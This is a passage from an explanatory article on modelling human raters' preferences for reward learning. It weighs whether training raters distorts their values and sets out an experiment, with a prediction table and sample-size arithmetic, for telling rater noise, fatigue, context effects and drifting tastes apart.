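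Preferences that agreed more closely with a model did not always lead to a better reward function. Most of the interventions improved the learned reward, but training people to use partial return in the original game led to poor results. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward with the partial-return model.

### The objection that training creates the preference

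If a developer trains raters to answer as a model predicts, the labels will fit the model whatever the raters prefer. A good fit then isn't evidence that the model describes people's preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how a person turns their reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, because participants had learned the scoring rules beforehand. The researchers could also check the learned reward against the true scores. But a rater who compares answers about politics or grief has no scoring rules, and training the rater might replace their own values with the developer's.

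The objection applies more to some interventions than to others. A fact-checking tool gives raters information relevant to values they already hold, whereas a question about immediate outcomes asks them to ignore part of what they may care about. The labels provide some evidence of which of these has happened, because a change in β alone can't reverse a majority when there are no defaults.

A reversed majority is harder to interpret. The intervention may have replaced people's values, or it may have helped them notice that a polished response was mistaken. As with conflicting answers to two wordings, a developer could ask raters which answer they stand by. The developer could also check the result with untrained raters who have plenty of time.

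Leaving raters alone doesn't give neutral labels either, because every question has some wording and raters bring their own assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system. Dandekar (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. For example, someone who doubts that a robot can cross a narrow bridge may prefer the longer road. Developers should therefore decide what a label is meant to measure, tell raters, and record the exact wording they used.

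### A study that would separate the accounts

One experiment could test several of the accounts by showing the same pairs in different circumstances. Each test pair would be two written responses of ordinary length, one containing a deliberate error that about 75% of raters catch. Each pair would appear early in some sessions and late in others. It would sometimes follow a run of responses of similar quality, and sometimes a mix of excellent and terrible responses with the same average quality. Raters would judge some pairs again, either the next day or four weeks later. The order of pairs and the side on which each response appears would be random.

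The table shows what each account predicts if the share of correct choices drops from 75% to 70% whenever β falls. The last two columns compare answers that a rater gave early in two sessions, both after responses of similar quality.

| Account | Correct: early, after similar responses | Correct: late, after similar responses | Correct: early, after mixed responses | Same answer the next day | Same answer four weeks later |
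|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 75% | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Tiredness lowers β | 75% | 70% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Mixed responses lower β | 75% | 75% | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Raters' tastes differ and stay the same | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| Raters' tastes differ and drift over weeks | 75% | 75% | 75% | 67% | 62.5% |

In the last two rows, half the raters are right 90% of the time and half 60% of the time on any given day. If tastes drift, the membership of each half changes completely over four weeks. Memory could look like drift, because people are more likely to remember an answer from the day before than an older one. The researchers should therefore ask raters whether they recognise each pair, and analyse the unrecognised pairs separately.

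The table describes a single pair, so it can't show whether β differs between pairs. To test that, the test set should include closed loops of comparisons (A with B, B with C, and C with A). It should also include pairs of equally good options, to distinguish a fall in β from a new default. Asking half the raters a differently worded question would test whether their preferences depend on the wording.

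A fall from 75% to 70% corresponds to a 23% reduction in β. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the study needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

independent judgements in each arm. Because the conditions are crossed, the same 2,500 judgements can test both position and preceding quality. Telling a 67% match rate from 62.5% takes about 1,800 repeated judgements at each delay.

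Judgements by the same person are not independent, so more are needed. If each arm has different raters who give 25 judgements each, and the correlation between one rater's judgements is 0.05, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Each arm then needs 2,750 judgements from 110 people. A small team can't reach the same precision by judging more pairs each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, and at the same correlation, even unlimited judgements from 20 people give no more information than 400 independent ones. Having every rater judge pairs in every condition is better, because steady differences between raters then cancel out. The number of raters still matters, since some people may tire or adapt much more than others.
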